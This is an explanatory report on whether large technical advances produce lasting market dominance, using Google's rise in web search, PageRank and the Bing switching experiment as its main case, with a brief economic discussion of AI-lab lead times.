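# Does a major technical advance lead to lasting dominance? Google's lead in web search and other cases

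## What does it mean for an early lead to last?

A team that makes a large technical advance may stay ahead of its rivals for decades, or they may catch up within months. Economists have long studied whether such leads last. Regulators face the same question when they decide whether to act against a dominant firm, and it now comes up in arguments about whether one AI developer could pull away from the rest. Google's lead in search is a useful place to begin. "Search" here means web search, which takes a few words from a user and returns a ranked list of web pages.

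In the late 1990s Google introduced a search engine that ranked pages much better than existing engines did. Rivals, including Microsoft's Bing, later narrowed the gap in quality, but Google kept most of the market. *The Top 6 Search Engines Market Share*, published by Search Engine Journal, cites figures from the web traffic firm StatCounter showing that Google had 90.01 percent of worldwide search traffic in March 2026 and Bing had 4.98 percent. Google's share has stayed between roughly 89 and 93 percent since 2015. If better technology alone had kept users with Google, some of them should have left as its technical advantage shrank.

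In this report, an early lead is the lead a team gains from a large technical advance, no matter when it entered the market. Yahoo and AltaVista were running before Google, and UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, a history of research on whether the first entrant wins, lists Google among the followers.

### Four ways to measure a lead

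A quality lead is the amount by which one team's technology outperforms its nearest rival's on a stated measure. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) formalizes this idea in an economic model of two firms on a technology ladder, where a firm's gap is its own rung minus its rival's. When the gap is zero, the firms are neck and neck. Otherwise, the firm with the positive gap is the temporary leader and the other is the laggard. The paper also limits the size of the gap through an assumption it calls automatic catching up, because products that are too far apart stop competing, as horse-drawn vehicles and cars did. This is a sensible way to model two firms in one market, but because the limit is assumed, the model cannot show whether a quality lead could grow indefinitely.

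Search engines have no built-in scale of quality, so anyone who claims that one leads in quality has to say how they measure it. The measure might be how often users click on a result, how fast results appear, or which engine people prefer after trying both. An engine can be ahead on one measure and behind on another.

A market lead is the amount by which one firm's share of users or revenue exceeds its nearest rival's. By StatCounter's figures, Google's market lead over Bing is about 85 percentage points worldwide. In the United States, where Google has 84.13 percent and Bing has 10.52 percent, it is about 74 points. These figures exclude the questions that people now put to AI chatbots, so the size of a market lead depends a good deal on how the market is defined.

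A company's lead in quality and its lead in market share can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, the leader's search engine answers 80 of every 100 queries well and has 40 percent of users, while its rival's answers 50 well and has 30 percent. Some years later, the leader's engine answers 90 well and has 85 percent of users, while the rival's answers 85 well and has 10 percent. The quality lead has shrunk from 30 points to 5, while the market lead has grown from 10 points to 75.

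Google's 90 percent share is a poor guide to how much better its results are. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid Google users in the United States to use Bing for two weeks and then let them choose freely. Of those who had switched for $10, 33 percent stayed with Bing. The economists still conclude that most people prefer Google, some of them strongly. The people who took the money probably minded leaving Google less than those who refused it, and some who stayed with Bing had simply got used to it.

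Two further measures matter when a field is moving quickly. A clock-time lead is how long the nearest rival will need to reach the leader's present level. An ideas lead is how many useful discoveries the leader has that its rival lacks. The distinction comes from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He argued in 2019 that the front-runner in AI could plausibly keep its lead through several years of very rapid progress. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew a central step of that argument because he had confused the two measures.

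In his toy model, each team makes new discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can already draw on. Suppose the leader has 80 ideas, the rival has 10, both keep everything secret, and both stocks double every year. The leader's ideas lead is 70. The rival will reach 20 ideas after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three, so the clock-time lead is three years. A year later, the leader has 160 ideas and the rival has 20. The ideas lead has doubled to 140, but the clock-time lead is still three years.

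Now suppose that published work also gives each team 140 new ideas a year. The rival reaches the leader's original 80 in less than six months. The leader has kept all its secrets but lost most of its clock-time lead. Kokotajlo concludes that clock-time leads shrink automatically as the pace of innovation rises. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a team needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. He presents the model as a toy, and it isn't based on data. It also leaves open which measure of a lead matters for a given purpose. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" when a reader of his review asked whether the power to dominate others might depend on the ideas lead instead.

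### What would count as sustained dominance

A firm has sustained dominance if it is still ahead, on the same measure, after rivals have matched its original advance and made several rounds of improvements of their own. A firm that is ahead only because nobody has yet copied its invention does not qualify, however large its lead. Evidence against sustained dominance would be a lead that disappears once rivals copy the advance, or a top position that changes hands with each new generation of the technology. In a mixed case, a firm loses most of its quality lead but keeps its market lead. Calling such a firm dominant is ambiguous, because it dominates the market but not the technology.

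The number of years is only a rough measure of how durable a lead is. Five years at the top of a fast-moving field may be a harder test of a leader than twenty years in an industry where nobody invents anything.

A firm can also keep a long lead by chance. If market shares drifted at random from year to year, a firm with a large share would still stay in front for a long time, because its rivals would need many lucky years in a row to overtake it. Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, used 23 years of data on 45 Japanese industries to compare real leaders with a similar benchmark, in which a firm's prospects depend on its present position and not on how it got there. In at least some industries, leadership lasted longer than the benchmark predicts. A long lead needs an explanation beyond chance only if it lasts longer than chance would predict.

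The answer can also depend on how success is measured. UCLA's Marvin Lieberman and Stanford's David Montgomery, whose 1988 review started much of the research on first entrants, objected to studies that treated a large market share as proof that going first had helped. The first firm in a market will have the biggest share at some point whether or not it succeeds. In a 1997 study described by UCLA Anderson Review, Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon found that studies using market share were far more likely to report an advantage for pioneers. When they set aside market share and several other design choices they doubted, they found no evidence of an advantage.

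### Forces that extend a lead, and forces that end it

The more a first success depended on luck, the less it helps predict the next one. A team may find something important because it is better than its rivals, or because it happened to try the right thing first. If ten equally able teams work on a problem and each has the same chance of making the next advance, the team that made the last one has one chance in ten of making the next, and one in a hundred of making the next two. Quality leads should be short in such a field, and should last longer the more a first success reflects lasting skill. Lieberman, after decades of watching this research, thinks that luck plays a larger role in whether pioneers gain an advantage than researchers like to admit.

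Increasing returns, in which being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, can turn even a lucky start into a lasting position. The economist W. Brian Arthur, who developed the modern theory, contrasts this with the ordinary case, such as hydropower in Norway. The country has only so many good sites for dams, so each further dam costs more, and hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil. When a product gains value from having more users, a lead tends to grow instead. One firm gets ahead "by chance or clever strategy" (Arthur, *Increasing Returns*) and may go on to take most of the market without being the best. Arthur gives Google's competition with Yahoo and AltaVista as an example.

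Such a process ends in lock-in, in which the leader keeps its position even if a rival offers something as good or better. *Competing Technologies* (2010) tested lock-in by simulating buyers who choose between two technologies, A and B. After A had captured two-thirds of the market, the simulation gave B a breakthrough that cut one group of buyers' natural inclination towards A to a tenth of its former value and raised their inclination towards B. B generally still failed to win the market back, although an in-between path appeared when the market was large enough. Because the simulation used chosen settings, it shows that a better product can arrive too late, but not how often this happens in real markets.

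An early lead can also last because investors and skilled staff prefer to join a project they think will win, and their money and work then help it to win. Sociologists use the term "Matthew effect" for early recognition that attracts further recognition and resources beyond what merit explains. A leader can also pay for research out of its own sales. *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $109.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than a year before. It is unclear whether money on that scale preserves a lead in quality, because investors can back a challenger just as easily, and may prefer to if the leader seems slow.

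Several forces work against a leader. One is imitation, in which a rival adopts the leader's technology, or something that does the same job, without having to make the original discovery. Imitation usually costs less than discovery because the imitator already knows that the technology can work. *Critical phenomena in the market of competing firms induced by state interventionism* (2021) describes a simulated market in which bankruptcies, mergers, spin-off companies, government support or copying of the leader could change the general level of technology. Copying the leader had the largest effect in the long run. However, this result concerns the market as a whole, and followers can improve a great deal without overtaking the leader.

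Staff who leave take knowledge with them, including much that nobody has written down. In June 2026 Alphabet's shares fell roughly 7 percent after two of its most prominent AI researchers went to rivals. One of them, Stan reports, was Noam Shazeer, who joined OpenAI. He co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design on which most large language models are now based. Publishing research also passes knowledge to rivals, as when OpenAI built ChatGPT on the design Google's researchers had published. But secrecy can weaken a lead too. Kokotajlo's review points out that a firm that hoards its innovations gives up the money it could have made by selling them, and a less secretive competitor may outgrow it.

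New technology can make the old advance irrelevant, so a follower may leapfrog the leader without first catching up on the old technology. *The evolving boundary of green technology* (2025), summarising earlier work on how countries catch up, describes such changes as openings for new entrants to bypass established paths of development. In mobile telephony, European firms that had pioneered second-generation (2G) networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation (3G) arrived, according to a 2016 study that UCLA Anderson Review describes.

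This seems to conflict with the simulation in which lock-in held against a breakthrough. The difference may be that phone customers can change networks and still call everyone they could call before, so other people's use of the leading network gave them little reason to stay. Where users depend on one another's choice of product, a breakthrough would have to be much larger to have the same effect.

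### What one famous case can show

Google's history can show that an outcome is possible. One well-documented counterexample is enough to refute the claim that rivals always compete away a market lead once they come close in quality. Studying a case closely can also suggest which forces to look for elsewhere. But one case cannot show how often large advances lead to lasting dominance, because measuring that also requires counting the teams that made large advances and then lost their lead.

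Those teams are hard to find. In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis searched historical records and found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and were missing from researchers' samples. Researchers had instead counted later entrants that survived as pioneers. Lieberman calls the missing firms "the invisible elephant in the room", and UCLA Anderson Review reports that he still considers the problem unsolved.

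Recalling examples from memory introduces a similar bias, even without a dataset. Imagine that 100 teams each make a large advance, and 10 still lead twenty years later. Someone listing technology leaders from memory will name most of the 10, perhaps a few spectacular collapses, and hardly any of the teams whose lead ended quietly. The list might look much the same if 60 teams had lasted. Choosing Google as the example introduces this bias from the start, since people discuss its early advance so much partly because it went on to win.

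A single case is also weak evidence about causes. Google had good technology, a growing stock of user data, a lot of money and contracts that made it the default, meaning the engine that a device or browser uses unless the user changes it. Because it had most of these at the same time, we can't tell from its success alone which of them mattered. Richard Makadok and Kubilay Cirik proposed in 2023 that researchers compare a pioneer with what the same firm would have become had it not pioneered, since a strong firm might have done well either way. Nobody can observe what Google would have become in that case, so the nearest substitute is to study a set of teams chosen by the advance they made, before looking at how they ended up.

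## How did Google pull ahead in web search?

AltaVista would belong in a set chosen that way. Researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation launched it in December 1995, nearly three years before Google became a company. Its crawler, the program that follows links and downloads pages, could cover far more of the web than earlier ones, and AltaVista indexed the full text of those pages. By November 1997 it claimed to handle about 20 million searches a day. Less than four years later, Google had taken its place.

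### Search before Google

A full-text search engine works much like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it stores a list of the pages that contain it. When someone types two words, the engine finds the pages on both lists and then ranks them. Most engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages by their text. A page scored higher the more often it used the words in the query, and rare words counted for more than common ones.

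This method came from research on small, orderly collections, such as scientific papers. *Beyond Relevance Ranking* (Li and Rafsky, 1997) pointed out that it assumes the documents are about equally good and their writers aren't trying to manipulate the ranking. Neither was true of the web. *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* (Jon Kleinberg, 1997) reported that more than a million pages used the word "Harvard", and the university's home page was not the one that used it most. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), by Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, reported that only one of the top four commercial engines listed its own search page among the first ten results for its own name.

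Ranking pages by their words also encouraged spam. The owner of a pornographic site could fill its pages with popular search terms, in the same colour as the background so that visitors would not see them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie writes in *The Future of Search* (2025) that by the late 1990s, a search for "skiing" or "best colleges" could bring up a list of links to porn.

Meanwhile, search companies were losing interest in search. They sold banner advertising, so they earned more when people stayed on their sites, while a good search engine quickly sends people elsewhere. So many became portals, which offered news, email and shopping alongside search. Excite, Lycos and AltaVista all reduced their investment in search technology, according to *Need for Speed?* (Frawley and Fahy, 2019), a history of the industry based on documents and 26 interviews.

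AltaVista had a plain search page until January 1999. Over the following year its owners added financial news, free dial-up internet access and price comparisons, and increased the staff from 80 to more than 600. AltaVista also kept changing owners. Compaq agreed to buy Digital, AltaVista's original owner, in January 1998, then in June 1999 sold 83 percent of AltaVista to the internet company CMGI for about $2.3 billion, mostly in stock. The dot-com crash ended plans for a stock market listing. In 2003 the advertising firm Overture bought AltaVista for $140 million.

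The portal strategy probably hurt AltaVista, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Yahoo was also a portal and still had 32 percent of US searches in 2004. Yahoo had started as a directory and bought its search results from other companies, including AltaVista between 1996 and 1998. AltaVista was known mainly for its search engine, so it had more to lose when someone built a better one. Frawley and Fahy also did their interviews after Google had won, and hindsight makes AltaVista's choices seem more obviously wrong than they may have seemed in 1999.

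### How PageRank works

Brin and Page were PhD students at Stanford University when they developed Google's ranking method, PageRank. Page saw that a link to a web page resembles a citation of a scientific paper. A page is probably worth reading if many pages link to it, especially if those pages are good themselves. Each page's rating therefore depends on the ratings of other pages, which may depend in turn on its own, but a computer can calculate them all by starting with a guess and correcting it repeatedly.

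PageRank models someone surfing the web at random. At each step, the surfer usually clicks a link on the current page, with each link equally likely, but sometimes jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of steps the surfer spends on it in the long run.

The damping factor, d, is the probability that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85, so the surfer jumps on about 15% of steps. Without these jumps, the surfer could get stuck in a group of pages that link only to each other.

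Suppose the web has N pages, and the pages T1 to Tn link to page A. Let C(T1) be the number of links on page T1, and so on. Then:

PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

The first term is the chance that the surfer reaches A by a random jump, and the second is the chance of reaching it through a link. Each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, so a link is worth half as much if the page it's on has two links instead of one. Brin and Page's paper misdescribes d as the chance of a jump. It also leaves out the division by N, which makes every rank N times larger but doesn't change their order. Page's patent, *Method for scoring documents in a linked database*, defines the ranks so that they add up to one, as they do here.

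The patent includes an example web of three pages. Page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d at 0.85, every page gets 0.15/3, or 0.05, from random jumps. Each page starts with a rank of one third. In the first round, C receives half of A's rank and all of B's, for a new rank of 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.333/2 + 0.333), or 0.475. The computer does the same for A and B, then starts another round from the three new ranks.

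| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After round 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| After round 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| After round 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Final ranks | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

The numbers swing back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts, and their first three decimals stop changing within about fifteen rounds. In the long run, the surfer is on A for 38.8 percent of steps, on B for 21.5 percent and on C for 39.7 percent.

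If pages were ranked by counting incoming links instead, A and B would tie with one each, and C would be well ahead with two. PageRank puts A far above B because A's link comes from C, which ranks highly and links to nothing else, while B gets only half of the rank A passes on. C is barely ahead of A, because every link the surfer follows from C leads to A.

The ranks don't depend on the search query, so an engine can calculate them in advance. Brin and Page said that a medium-sized workstation could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours.

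### Other people had the same idea

At least two other researchers were using links to rank pages at about the same time. One was Robin Li, who later co-founded the Chinese search company Baidu and published in the 1990s as Yanhong Li. He built an engine called RankDex at the American company IDD Information Services. He applied for a patent in February 1997, and the US patent office granted it more than two years later as *Hypertext Document Retrieval System and Method* (Li, 1999). Page's patent describes RankDex as earlier work.

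RankDex counted each link to a page as a vote, weighted by how well the link's anchor text (the words a user clicks on) matched the query. If a hundred sites linked to a page with the words "Java tutorial", the page would rank well in a search for those words regardless of its own text, so stuffing it with keywords would not help. With this method, RankDex put Netscape's home page first in a search for "netscape", which Li and Rafsky said most engines failed to do.

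RankDex mainly lacked the circular part of PageRank, so a link from an obscure page counted as much as a link from Yahoo's home page if the link text was the same. This made it easier to manipulate by creating many worthless pages with links. RankDex also searched only the text of links, so it could not find a page that nobody had linked to. Its index covered about 5.3 million documents, while the largest engines were approaching 100 million.

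Even so, RankDex impressed at least some people who tried it. In a July 1997 post titled *Hyperlink Search Engine*, Dan Fabulich called it "the best search engine I've seen yet" and said he would love to see AltaVista or HotBot do something similar.

Kleinberg, then working largely at an IBM research centre, first described a different approach in an IBM report in May 1997. He gave every page two scores, one as an authority on a topic and one as a hub, meaning a page that links to many authorities. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. As with PageRank, a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle, rescaling them each time so that they don't grow without limit.

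The hubs help separate pages that are good on a topic from pages that are merely popular. When Kleinberg ranked pages for the query "java" by counting links, two good sites about the programming language came near the top, but so did advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon Books. A hub for Java programmers would link to the two programming sites and probably not to the others.

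Kleinberg's method had a practical drawback, because it calculated new scores for each query. It took the top 200 results from an engine such as AltaVista, added pages that linked to or from them, and analysed the resulting set of 1,000 to 5,000 pages. PageRank did most of its calculation before the user searched, which suited a service intended to answer millions of queries a day. The advantage of Kleinberg's scores was that they were specific to the topic.

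His work also attracted attention. In July 1998, MIT Technology Review's *Untangling Web Searches* presented it as a possible remedy for poor search results. *Automatic resource compilation by analyzing hyperlink structure and associated text*, presented at the same 1998 conference as Google's paper, describes another system that used his work.

Google therefore began with a small lead in ideas. Several people had come up with the most important idea within about two years of each other, and all of them had published some version of it. If Brin and Page had worked on something else, another team would probably soon have built a large engine on the same principle. AltaVista could have done so, since it already had the crawler, the index and the users.

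### What Google did differently

Google's first engine combined several methods that other engines used separately or not at all. It had a full-text index, like AltaVista, and it used anchor text, like RankDex, attaching the text of a link to the page it points to. Brin and Page credited this idea to the World Wide Web Worm, a 1994 search engine, but they applied it on a much larger scale, with 259 million links from a crawl of 24 million pages. Google also recorded the size of the type and how close together the search words appeared.

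To rank a page for a one-word query, Google counted how often the word appeared in each place, such as the title, the body or the anchor text of links to the page, and gave each place its own weight. After a certain number of appearances, further ones added nothing, so a spammer who repeated "car" a thousand times gained little over someone who used it a few times. Google then combined the resulting score with PageRank. Brin and Page designed the formula so that no single factor could have too much influence.

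Sergey Brin and Larry Page believed that Google gave better results than the major commercial engines for most searches, but their 1998 paper, "The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine", offered little evidence. It left out a full user study as beyond its scope and showed the results of one search, for "bill clinton". Google returned several pages from the White House website, while most of the major engines returned none. Google's rapid growth suggests that many users also found its results better. But the paper doesn't measure how much better they were, so it can't show how much of that lead rivals later closed.

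PageRank didn't end spam either. MacKenzie describes how the Google engineer Matt Cutts organised a "Look for Porn Day" before each new version of the index, with home-baked cookies for colleagues who found some.

The method required Google to crawl as much of the web as it could. A page does not list the pages that link to it, so Google could find those links only by downloading the other pages. Even after raising $25 million from investors in 1999, it could not afford enough powerful computers for this. Its engineers instead lined metal trays with cork and filled them with cheap parts of the kind found in ordinary PCs. One early employee remembered more than 1,500 of these machines crammed into a rented space in a Santa Clara data centre.

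Cheap machines often fail, and in early 2000 this nearly became a disaster for Google. Its crawlers kept breaking down, and at times it could not update its index at all, so stale results were a weakness for a while. Its engineers then wrote software that spread the work over thousands of machines and kept running when some of them crashed. MacKenzie argues that this software had consequences well beyond search. It was also probably harder to copy than PageRank, because a rival needed both the design and engineers who could make it work. Two Google engineers published much of the design in 2004.

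By June 2000 Google's crawlers had covered more than a billion pages. The figures below are in millions of pages. Google's figure for 2000 comes from MacKenzie, and the rest come from Frawley and Fahy.

| | AltaVista | Inktomi | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 140 | 110 | 24 |
| 2000 | 270 | 450 | more than 1,000 |
| 2002 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

These comparisons are rough, partly because companies could count pages differently. Google could return a page it had never downloaded, using only the text of links to it, and a company might or might not count such pages. But the table suggests that size was not Google's original advantage. Its index was about a sixth as large as AltaVista's in 1998 and far larger in 2000, shortly before Google overtook AltaVista in popularity. By 2002 Inktomi, which supplied search results to other websites, had a larger index than Google.

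Speed wasn't an original advantage either. The 1998 prototype took between one and ten seconds to answer most queries, and a first search for the phrase "search engines" took 9.63 seconds. AltaVista had a plain page before Google did, but gave it up. Frawley and Fahy conclude that Google recognised how much the qualities users wanted mattered, including speed and a clean page, but did not invent them. It was easier for Google to send people away quickly because it did not start selling advertising until 2000, and then found a way to do so that didn't depend on keeping them on its site.

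### From prototype to market leader

In 2000 Google agreed to supply search results to Yahoo, replacing Inktomi. Yahoo was then receiving about 900 million hits a day, so the agreement brought Google's results to many people who had not chosen Google and may never have heard of it. The agreement also makes Google's market share that year hard to measure.

The audience research firm Media Metrix found that 7 percent of internet users used Google in 2000, compared with 17.7 percent for AltaVista. These figures count each person once per site, however often they searched, and a person who used both engines counted for both. Other accounts give Google about 25 percent for the same year, but that figure must measure something different. It would make more sense as a share of all searches, especially if it included those that Google answered for Yahoo.

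Media Metrix's figures show Google overtaking AltaVista between December 2000 and May 2001. The search analyst Danny Sullivan called this the "Google-AltaVista X", after the shape the two companies' lines made on a chart. AltaVista had been available for five years by then, and Google had been a company for less than three.

Google's lead over Yahoo was much smaller. Frawley and Fahy report that Google had 34 percent of the US market in 2003. For 2004, comScore, a firm that tracked the searches of a large panel of internet users, put Google at 35 percent, Yahoo at 32 percent and Microsoft's MSN at 16 percent. Other firms measured traffic at the websites people visited and found a higher share for Google.

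These percentages count searches by the site where people made them, so they understate how widely people used Google's technology while it was supplying Yahoo. If Yahoo's share in 2003 was close to its share in 2004, Google's engine handled roughly two-thirds of US searches in 2003. But much of that audience came through Yahoo, which had bought Inktomi and, through Overture, AltaVista, and which replaced Google's results with its own in 2004. That year, comScore put Google's share of searches three percentage points above Yahoo's.

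## Why did Google keep the market when rivals narrowed the gap?

When Yahoo switched to its own search results in 2004, Google gained a rival with a large audience and comparable technology. In early 2005 Microsoft's MSN site, which had been buying results from Inktomi and other companies, also switched to its own engine. Microsoft renamed that engine twice, then relaunched it as Bing in June 2009. The next month Yahoo agreed to take its results from Bing, and in 2010 it stopped using its own engine in the United States, which left Google with one large rival there instead of two.

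### How close did Bing come?

By 2012 Microsoft was confident enough in Bing to invite the public to compare it with Google. On its website Bing It On, visitors saw both engines' results for the same search side by side, without logos, and picked the better set. After five searches they learned which engine they had preferred. Microsoft claimed in advertisements that people chose Bing nearly two to one, citing a test of about 1,000 people that it had commissioned.

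Ian Ayres of Yale Law School and his colleagues checked the claim in a 2013 paper, *Randomized Experiments Assessing the Accuracy of Microsoft's "Bing It On" Challenge*. They paid about 1,000 people to take the test on Microsoft's website. Google's results were preferred by 53 percent and Bing's by 41 percent, and the rest had no preference. The team also randomly assigned people to use searches the site suggested, popular searches, or searches of their own. Bing did better on the suggested searches, so the choice of searches could affect the result.

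Google won this test narrowly, but its lead in the market was much larger. According to comScore, it then had about two-thirds of US searches, and Bing had less than a fifth. A small advantage in quality can produce a large one in market share, even when people choose freely. Someone who finds Google's results better in six searches out of ten, and can't tell in advance which six, has good reason to use Google for all ten. If most people slightly prefer the same engine's results, most of them will use that engine.

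The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later reviewed the evidence more thoroughly in an antitrust case. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had long been the best search engine, particularly on mobile devices. The evidence included a comparison in which Apple rated Bing about equal to Google on desktop computers and worse elsewhere.

Google's market lead was also larger on phones. In 2020 Google handled about 89 percent of US searches overall and about 95 percent of those on mobile devices. Quality could explain this difference, but defaults could explain it just as well, because Google was the default on nearly every phone, whereas Windows computers came with a Microsoft browser that used Bing.

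### What happened when people tried Bing

Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes which search engine people use and tracks what they do next. Allcott and colleagues ran one in the spring of 2024. They recruited US desktop users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. Of these participants, 96 percent did most of their searches on Google. The economists randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

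People in the Active Choice group had to choose a default search engine, and then received step-by-step help to set it. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users chose Bing, so the trouble of changing a setting does not explain why most of them stayed with Google. Asking people to choose also had little effect in Europe. After the European Union ruled against Google in 2018, the company began asking people with new Android devices to choose a search engine. Google lost less than two percentage points of market share as a result, according to the economists' summary of their own work in ProMarket.

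In the Switch Bonus group, 58 percent of Google users accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. They then made the same kind of choice as the Active Choice group, with the same help. As mentioned earlier, 33 percent of those who had switched stayed with Bing. When the economists later asked them why, 66 percent said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57 percent said that they had got used to it (they could give both reasons).

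Smaller groups received offers of $1 or $25. The $1 offer raised Bing's share of that group's searches to 31 percent during the two weeks, so many people must have cared little which engine they used. But the $25 offer raised the share only to 74 percent, because some people were very reluctant to leave Google even for two weeks.

The Default Change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Afterward, nobody reminded them to change back or asked them to choose again. Of the Google users in this group, 81 percent accepted. Among those who made the change, Bing's share of searches was 66 percent after one week, 60 percent after two and 46 percent after two months. When the economists asked some of the people who still used Bing why they did, 38 percent said they preferred it and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

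The experiment also included a few dozen people who already used Bing. When the economists made them choose a search engine, 14 percent moved to Google. Paying Bing users to use Google for two weeks did not make it any more popular with them, probably because they already knew what Google was like. Most Google users had no such experience of Bing.

Google users had very low expectations of Bing. For half of the participants with a $10 offer, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on every page without their knowledge. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and these participants rated Bing lower than those who saw its normal results did. Google users had started out expecting Bing's results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

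The spoiled results had little effect on which engine people chose. They reduced Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, though a fall of up to 9 points would also fit the data. Mehta's ruling describes internal Google experiments that similarly suggested the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. If users respond so little to worse results, a rival can't expect to win many of them with small improvements to its own.

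### Three reasons for staying with Google

People might stay with a search engine because switching is a nuisance, because they never think about it, or because they believe the alternative is worse than it is. Allcott and colleagues call these switching costs, inattention and misperceptions. Because all three can have the same effect, the economists had to find a comparison between groups that isolates each one.

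Comparing the Active Choice group with the control group gives an estimate of the switching cost. The two groups had the same beliefs about Bing, but only the Active Choice group got help changing the setting. If the nuisance of switching had been holding many people back, the help would have led many of them to switch. Hardly anyone did, so the estimated cost is equivalent to only 0.4 cents per fortnight.

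Comparing the Switch Bonus group with the Active Choice group after the payments ended shows the effect of mistaken beliefs. Both groups had chosen a search engine freely and with the same help, but only the Switch Bonus group had been offered money to try Bing. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22 percent of searches in the Switch Bonus group, including people who had refused the money, and 2.5 percent in the Active Choice group.

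To measure inattention, the economists compare the Default Change group with the Switch Bonus group. Many people in both groups had used Bing, but only those in the Switch Bonus group had to choose a search engine afterwards. Bing's share settled at about 40 percent in the Default Change group and 22 percent in the Switch Bonus group. From this gap, the economists estimate that 34 percent of users never reconsider their search engine.

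They then put the three together in a model. For people whose browser starts with Google as the default, it gives Bing's share as:

Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S(g − c)

φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider, g is how much better people believe Bing is than Google, and c is the switching cost, spread over the time a person expects to use the new engine. S gives the fraction of attentive people who would choose Bing at a given value of g − c. For most people g is negative, meaning they believe Bing is worse. In the model, the typical user of Google's Chrome browser would have to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after having tried it.

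Even that small change of 21 cents sways many people, because so many are close to indifferent. If everyone knew what Bing was like, S would be about 18 percent among Chrome users. Multiplying that by 0.66, the fraction of people who ever reconsider, gives Bing a share of about 12 percent, compared with its actual share of about 1 percent.

The table shows the model's predictions for the US desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only two engines. The last column gives the change in value to users, in dollars per person per year.

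| | Google's share (%) | Bing's share (%) | Value to users ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 88.9 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1 | 10.9 | +5.47 |
| Everyone knows the quality of both | 79.7 | 20.3 | +0.32 |
| Both of these, with no switching cost | 75.8 | 24.2 | +5.92 |
| Choice screen for Chrome users only | 87.6 | 12.4 | +0.07 |
| Bing is the default on all browsers | 50.1 | 49.9 | −72.93 |
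| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1 | 25.9 | +0.06 |

Making everyone choose a search engine slightly helps Google, because more people leave Bing than join it. Giving users accurate beliefs helps Bing, but much less if a third of them never act on those beliefs. Removing all the obstacles raises Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent, more than would be expected from the separate effects of choice and accurate beliefs. The economists explain that most people have two independent reasons to use Google, so removing one still leaves the other: it is their default, and they would choose it anyway because they think it's better.

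In these figures, Google's lead on desktop falls from about 78 percentage points to about 52 when the obstacles disappear. So the obstacles account for roughly a third of the lead, and people's preferences for the rest. This may understate the effect of defaults over the years, because the model takes the two engines' present quality largely as given. With twice as many users, Bing might have attracted more investment, and people who have used one engine for most of their lives may prefer it partly for that reason.

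The experiment has other limits. It covered only desktop computers, although Google's position is strongest on phones, where switching may also be harder. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than US adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engine for $10. The final analysis uses 1,461 of the 2,354 participants, because some did not meet the economists' requirements and others dropped out. Only 136 of these were in the Default Change group and 149 in the Active Choice group. Some participants' answers suggest that two weeks of use may have created a habit instead of correcting a belief, though the economists report that the predicted market shares are almost the same either way.

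Several of the economists have ties to Google or Microsoft. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and Leon Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Matthew Gentzkow has consulted for Google on litigation and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. Microsoft also gave the team Bing data but, according to ProMarket, had no right to review the paper. Three of the five have since contributed to outside briefs in the court case over Google's contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) lists one by Allcott and Gentzkow and another by a group of economists that includes the fifth author, Tobias Salz.

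### The case over default contracts

The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024. US law lets a firm win a monopoly by having a better product, but Mehta found that Google had kept its monopoly illegally, through contracts that made it the exclusive default search engine on browsers and phones. Google was paying companies such as Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, about $26 billion a year in total for default positions.

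Google argues that partners such as Apple and Mozilla chose the engine their users preferred. In the brief that opened its appeal in May 2026, it said it had "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square". According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google also pointed out that Apple was free to promote other engines and already offered them in Safari's settings. Google said there was no evidence that its partners would have chosen a rival without the contracts. It also said Apple and Mozilla expected to earn the most advertising revenue from Google, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

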